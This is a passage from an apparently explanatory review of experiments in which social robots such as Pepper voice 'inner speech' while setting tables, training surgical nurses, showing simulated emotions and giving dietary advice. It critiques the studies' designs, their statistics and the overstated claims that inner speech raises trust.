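Both versions of Pepper had the same etiquette rules and moved the same pictures on the same tablet, so neither was better at setting the table. Yet the group that heard inner speech came to see the robot as more intelligent, while the controls came to see it as slightly less so. The intelligence scale includes the pairs incompetent versus competent and ignorant versus knowledgeable. If the difference is real, at least one group misjudged Pepper. People who heard the inner speech may have mistaken fluent talk for ability, or the controls may have underrated Pepper because they heard less about its knowledge of the rules.

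Participants in the study by Ambsdorf and colleagues avoided this mistake. They found the explaining robot livelier but not more intelligent or competent, which was correct, since both robots played equally well. The explanations didn't describe how the program chose its moves, because software matched each move to one of 12 hand-written rules after the program had chosen it.

Krantz and colleagues' results are less reassuring, because they suggest that talk can outweigh a visible fault. A talking robot that turned its head the wrong way when someone showed it an object scored 3.93 for intelligence, while a silent robot that looked at the object scored 3.31. These scores, too, come from separate experiments.

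When Bartneck and colleagues introduced the Godspeed questionnaire, they predicted that a robot's perceived intelligence would depend on its competence once people had used it long enough to notice its limits. Participants in Palermo had about 15 minutes, on a task that Pepper's software handled well. Someone who left with a higher opinion of Pepper's intelligence might rely on it too much in a harder task, even though their trust score had risen no more than anyone else's.

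## Later experiments in care, surgical training and dietary advice

The Palermo group has since studied tasks where a mistake could hurt someone, at least in the story participants are asked to imagine. The group had suggested that setting a lunch table involved too little risk for inner speech to affect trust, so an effect should be more likely in a riskier task. Researchers in Naples and Genoa have also tried self-talk in robots that learn or give advice.

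### A table for a resident with Alzheimer's disease

Pipitone, Seidita and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking practical wisdom through the inner voice of robots*, asked whether a robot's inner speech can help people look after someone with special needs. They were interested in phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which means judging well what to do in a particular situation, considering the context and other people's well-being. Chella (2023), in *Artificial consciousness*, follows Aristotle in holding that this ability comes from experience and cannot be reduced to rules. He hopes that robots will one day have an artificial version of it. The 2025 experiment had the more modest aim of seeing whether a robot could bring out practical wisdom in a person.

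Participants played a virtual game about an important lunch in a nursing home. Each participant laid the table for a resident with Alzheimer's disease, while the robot laid it for diners without special needs. One group worked with a robot that talked to itself, and a control group worked with one that did not. Afterwards both groups answered a questionnaire.

According to *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans*, a 2025 post about the study on a Springer Nature website, people who heard the inner speech, including those with no experience of care, were more aware of the right choices for the resident and felt more empathy. The post gives no figures, and Pipitone and colleagues call the results preliminary in their abstract.

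The control group makes this a better design than the first trust study, but it doesn't show why the inner speech helped. A robot that reasons aloud about caring for people also reminds its listener to think about care, and that reminder may matter more than the robot talking to itself.

The abstract and the post report awareness and empathy as outcomes, not trust. The post presents greater trust as an earlier finding and raises the question of whether a robot that people trust more might also make them wiser. The result doesn't depend on greater trust, because people can take a good point from a robot they don't especially trust. But influencing people's ethical choices is only useful if the robot reasons well. To find out whether listeners can tell good reasoning from bad, researchers would need a robot that sometimes reasons badly.

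### Preparing a surgical table

Pipitone, Cataldo and colleagues (2026), in *The robot and the nurse prepare for surgery*, did ask about trust. They turned the tablet game into a lesson for operating room nurses, who lay out the instruments before an operation. The tablet shows a green cloth with two rows of red points, and instruments the surgeon needs early go in the nearer row. Participants can drag an instrument into place, ask Pepper about it or have Pepper place it.

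Two people took part, a vascular surgeon and someone with no medical background. Pepper began by explaining the operation and its instruments. It talked to itself in the first session but not in the second, which covered a different operation. In a final test, Pepper showed them instruments to place and told them whether they were right. The test was only meant to make them aware of what they knew, so the evidence about learning is their own opinion.

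The questionnaire used a scale from 0 to 5, and the scores came out as follows.

| Measure | Surgeon's scores with and without inner speech | Layperson's scores with and without inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4 with, 3 without | 4 with, 3 without |
| Transparency | 5 with, 3 without | 4 with, 3 without |
| Reassurance | 4 with, 2 without | 4 with, 2 without |
| Learning | 4 with, 3 without | 4 with, 2 without |
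| Reinforcement of learning | 4 with, 3 without | 5 with, 2 without |

The session with inner speech always came first, so the design does not separate the effect of inner speech from the effect of order. The ratings could have changed because the robot was new to participants in the first session or because they had practice by the second.

The wording of the questions also favoured the first session. All three trust questions were about whether it was better than the second, for example whether the participant trusted the robot more. Each answer already compares the two sessions, and Pipitone and colleagues do not explain how they got a separate score for each. The question about trusting the robot more also counts towards reassurance. One of the transparency questions was whether participants could hear the robot's thoughts better in the first session, the only one in which Pepper voiced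 any.

The researchers averaged the answers for each score and rounded up to a whole number. Answers of 3, 3 and 4 average 3.33, which rounds up to 4, while three answers of 3 give a score of 3. The gap in trust could therefore come from a one-point difference on a single question.

The comparison would have been unfair even with neutral questions and a random order, because Pepper gave participants more help in the first session. When a participant picked up the suture scissors, Pepper could tell itself what they were for and where on the table they belonged. It then commented on whether the participant had put the instrument in the right place. In the second session it gave neither the hint nor the feedback, and spoke about an instrument only if the participant asked. In the table-setting study, the control group at least heard the same outer speech as the other participants.

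The self-talk reflects the software's lookups more closely than the fixed script of the table-setting study did. When someone touches the scissors, the software finds the linked facts in its knowledge base and builds a sentence from them. Words in that sentence lead to further facts, so cutting sutures leads to stitches, and stitches to sewing wounds. These facts make the lesson more informative, but they don't explain any decision by Pepper, because the participant chose the instrument.

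The pilot also does little to test whether inner speech matters more when the stakes are high. In the questionnaire, participants were asked to imagine an imminent operation, but there was no patient, and a surgeon knows that misplacing a picture of a scalpel cannot hurt anyone.

Pipitone and her colleagues describe this as a pilot and say that two people are too few for statistical conclusions and that larger studies should follow. The pilot is a reasonable way to find out whether the software works and whether a surgeon finds it usable. But they go too far when they write that the scores "affirm the hypotheses", or when they attribute the differences between the two participants to expertise. With one expert and one novice, any difference could come from something else about the two people.

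### Recognising Pepper's emotions

The group has also used inner speech to express simulated emotions. In *Inner Speech and Damasio's Theory for Modelling Robot's Emotions*, Corvaia, Pipitone and Chella (2025) based a system on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that emotions involve both bodily reactions and thought. Corvaia's doctoral thesis, *Robots' Inner Speech Meets Theories of Emotion*, explains that the software stores a pattern of activity across eight parts of Pepper's body for each emotion, adapted from maps of where people feel emotions. It picks the emotion whose pattern best matches the robot's simulated reaction. Pepper then talks to itself about the reaction. For example, it asks what is happening, answers that its chest is burning, identifies a misplaced spoon as the cause and considers moving it.

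In the test, 53 students aged 18 to 20 watched five scenes in which an actor set the virtual table with Pepper. After each scene, they described it in their own words and then chose one of five emotions. More than 70 percent mentioned or implied an emotion in their descriptions, and about 90 percent chose the one Pepper was meant to show, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing. In *Towards robot affective appraisal linking inner speech and emotion* (2026), Pipitone, Corvaia and Chella tested a different model of emotion on 54 students with seven scenes, and about 80 percent recognised the intended emotion.

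These rates are high, but neither test included a robot without inner speech. Some students may have guessed from the scene alone that the robot would be annoyed, since its partner keeps spoiling the table. In Corvaia's design, Pepper's chest tablet can also display the name of the emotion. She doesn't say whether it did so during the test, but if it did, the students could have read the emotion from the screen.

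Recognising an emotion is also different from trusting the robot. Someone might correctly see that Pepper is angry and trust it less because of it. Corvaia lists trust among the things this kind of evaluation can measure, but the results she reports cover only the emotions students saw in the robot.

Pepper's complaint of a burning chest is an odd sort of transparency, because it corresponds to a number in the software but Pepper has no heart rate. In the 2026 paper, Pipitone and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing and argue that hearing its reasoning makes people less likely to think it does, but they admit that such self-reflection could have the opposite effect. Their tests don't settle this, but a robot that complains of a burning chest seems more likely to mislead people than one that says the spoon is in the wrong place.

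### A robot that comments on its own learning

In *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues at the University of Naples tested inner speech in a robot that was learning a task. The robot was a Furhat, a talking head with a projected face, and it had to learn how to move two cubes between three pillars into an arrangement the participant had chosen. The 108 participants watched by video call, in three equal groups. One group heard inner speech, another saw facial expressions of emotion, and the third got a mixture of the two. No group watched the robot learn without either.

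The robot learned by trial and error. It kept an estimate of how much reward it could expect from each position, and after every move it calculated an error:

error = reward + γ × value of the new position − value of the old position

Here γ sets how much future rewards count. The error is positive when the move turned out better than expected and negative when it turned out worse. The sign and size of the error determined what the robot said or which face it made. An error between 0.1 and 1 produced "I am doing great", while a slightly negative one produced "I could have made a better choice".

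People wrote these phrases in advance, as in Palermo, but which one the robot said depended on an error calculated as it learned. The phrases are still easy to misread, because the error measures surprise, not skill. Once the robot has mastered the puzzle, its moves turn out as expected and the error shrinks towards zero. The phrases for the smallest positive errors are "Not bad" and "I am learning in baby steps", so the robot could then sound like a beginner.

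Participants had to press a stop button when they believed the robot had learned the best route. Those who heard inner speech pressed it earlier than those who saw facial expressions (p = 0.046). Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that inner speech is more transparent, but stopping earlier is better only if the robot has learned the route by then. The gap between when the robot had learned and when people pressed the button is a more informative measure, and it did not differ significantly between the groups. A Bonferroni correction for the three possible comparisons between groups would also lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which the earlier stopping result would not meet.

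The stop button is still a good idea, because it shows what people believe about the robot at a moment when the researchers know the truth. The Palermo trust studies had no comparable measure. Adding a silent robot as a control could show whether inner speech helps people judge a robot's abilities correctly, as calibrated trust requires.

The Naples team asked participants about safety, comfort and reliability instead of using a trust questionnaire, and found no significant differences between the groups. Like the Palermo group, they suspect that novelty hid any effect, since 71 percent of participants had never interacted with a robot. Combining speech and facial expressions made the robot seem warmer than inner speech alone did, but not more transparent.

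### A robot that gives dietary advice

Belcamino, Carfi and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance*, replaced the prewritten sentences with text from a language model. The team, from Genoa and Palermo, includes Chella. Their Pepper robot can register a new user, give information about a dish or plan a meal. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that links users to their allergies and nutritional needs, and dishes to their allergens.

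A request passes through several steps:

1. One call to the language model (LLaMA 3) works out which of the three tasks the user wants and picks out details such as names and dishes.
2. A second call produces the inner speech, a short note on whether the request contains enough information.
3. If something is missing, the robot asks for it. Someone who wants to register but gives only a name will hear a question about the rest.
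4. If the request is complete, the language model turns it into a database query.
5. For a meal plan, the query removes dishes with harmful allergens. A separate program using logical rules then looks for combinations close to the user's nutritional targets, within 10 percent.
6. The language model explains the result to the user.

The inner speech determines whether the robot asks a question or searches the database, and the software includes earlier notes in later prompts. Someone who hears it therefore learns about a step that affects what the robot does next, but not how the language model produced the note. The logic program chooses the meal, and the language model describes the choice afterwards.

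Belcamino and colleagues tested whether people could follow the inner speech by giving 14 participants 21 samples of it, without the user's request or the robot's reply. Participants described in their own words what the user had asked for and what the robot was going to do. Answers earned one point each for identifying the robot's aim, the details it needed and whether the request was complete. The average was 2.81 out of 3, excluding three samples where the request was outside the robot's abilities. The lowest score, 2.00, was for a case where the user changed the subject halfway through.

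This is better evidence of transparency than anything from the table-setting experiments, because participants had to show that they understood the robot instead of just saying so. A supervisor checked their answers by hand. But the study didn't compare inner speech with other kinds of speech, such as explanations addressed to the user.

The robot is also much quicker than the self-talking Pepper, which took about a minute to start moving at the real lunch table. The robot's inner speech is ready after about 3.6 seconds, and a full meal plan takes about 14 seconds. Belcamino and colleagues still find this too slow for natural conversation.

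### How the group describes its findings on trust

In the controlled study, Pipitone and colleagues found that trust rose by about the same amount with and without inner speech. The group's later summaries rarely mention this result. *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans*, the post about the nursing home study, states that "people tend to trust the robot more" when it thinks aloud, but names no study to support this. Corvaia and colleagues write in their abstract that recent investigations "demonstrated" an improvement in trust. *Inner Speech for Ethics by Design* (Pipitone, Chella and De Caro, 2026) also describes inner speech as enhancing trust.

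Where the papers give references for the claim, the studies do not support it:

- In the surgical paper, Pipitone and colleagues cite the 2021 *iScience* experiment and the first trust study. The *iScience* experiment had one participant and did not measure trust, and Pipitone and Chella list only functionality and transparency among its highlights. The first trust study did find a rise, but it had no control group.
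- In the 2026 paper on emotion, Pipitone and colleagues cite the *iScience* experiment again, together with the article by Geraci and colleagues, which proposes that inner speech could raise trust but does not test it.

In the surgical paper, Pipitone and her colleagues also cite the controlled study, but for a different point. They say that participants felt little stress during the lunch-table task and that this influenced the outcome, without mentioning that the study found no detectable difference in trust.

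The controlled study was too small to rule out a modest extra benefit from inner speech, but that does not show that the benefit exists.

Belcamino and colleagues report the controlled study more accurately, citing it only for animacy and intelligence. They call these "key attributes that underpin trust", although in that study the two ratings rose more with inner speech and trust did not. They state in their abstract that the dietary robot's transparency strengthens trust, but their own test did not measure trust, and in their conclusion they recommend a user study to check this. In the 2026 emotion paper, Pipitone and colleagues also plan to measure trust, over repeated sessions in which people work with the robot themselves.
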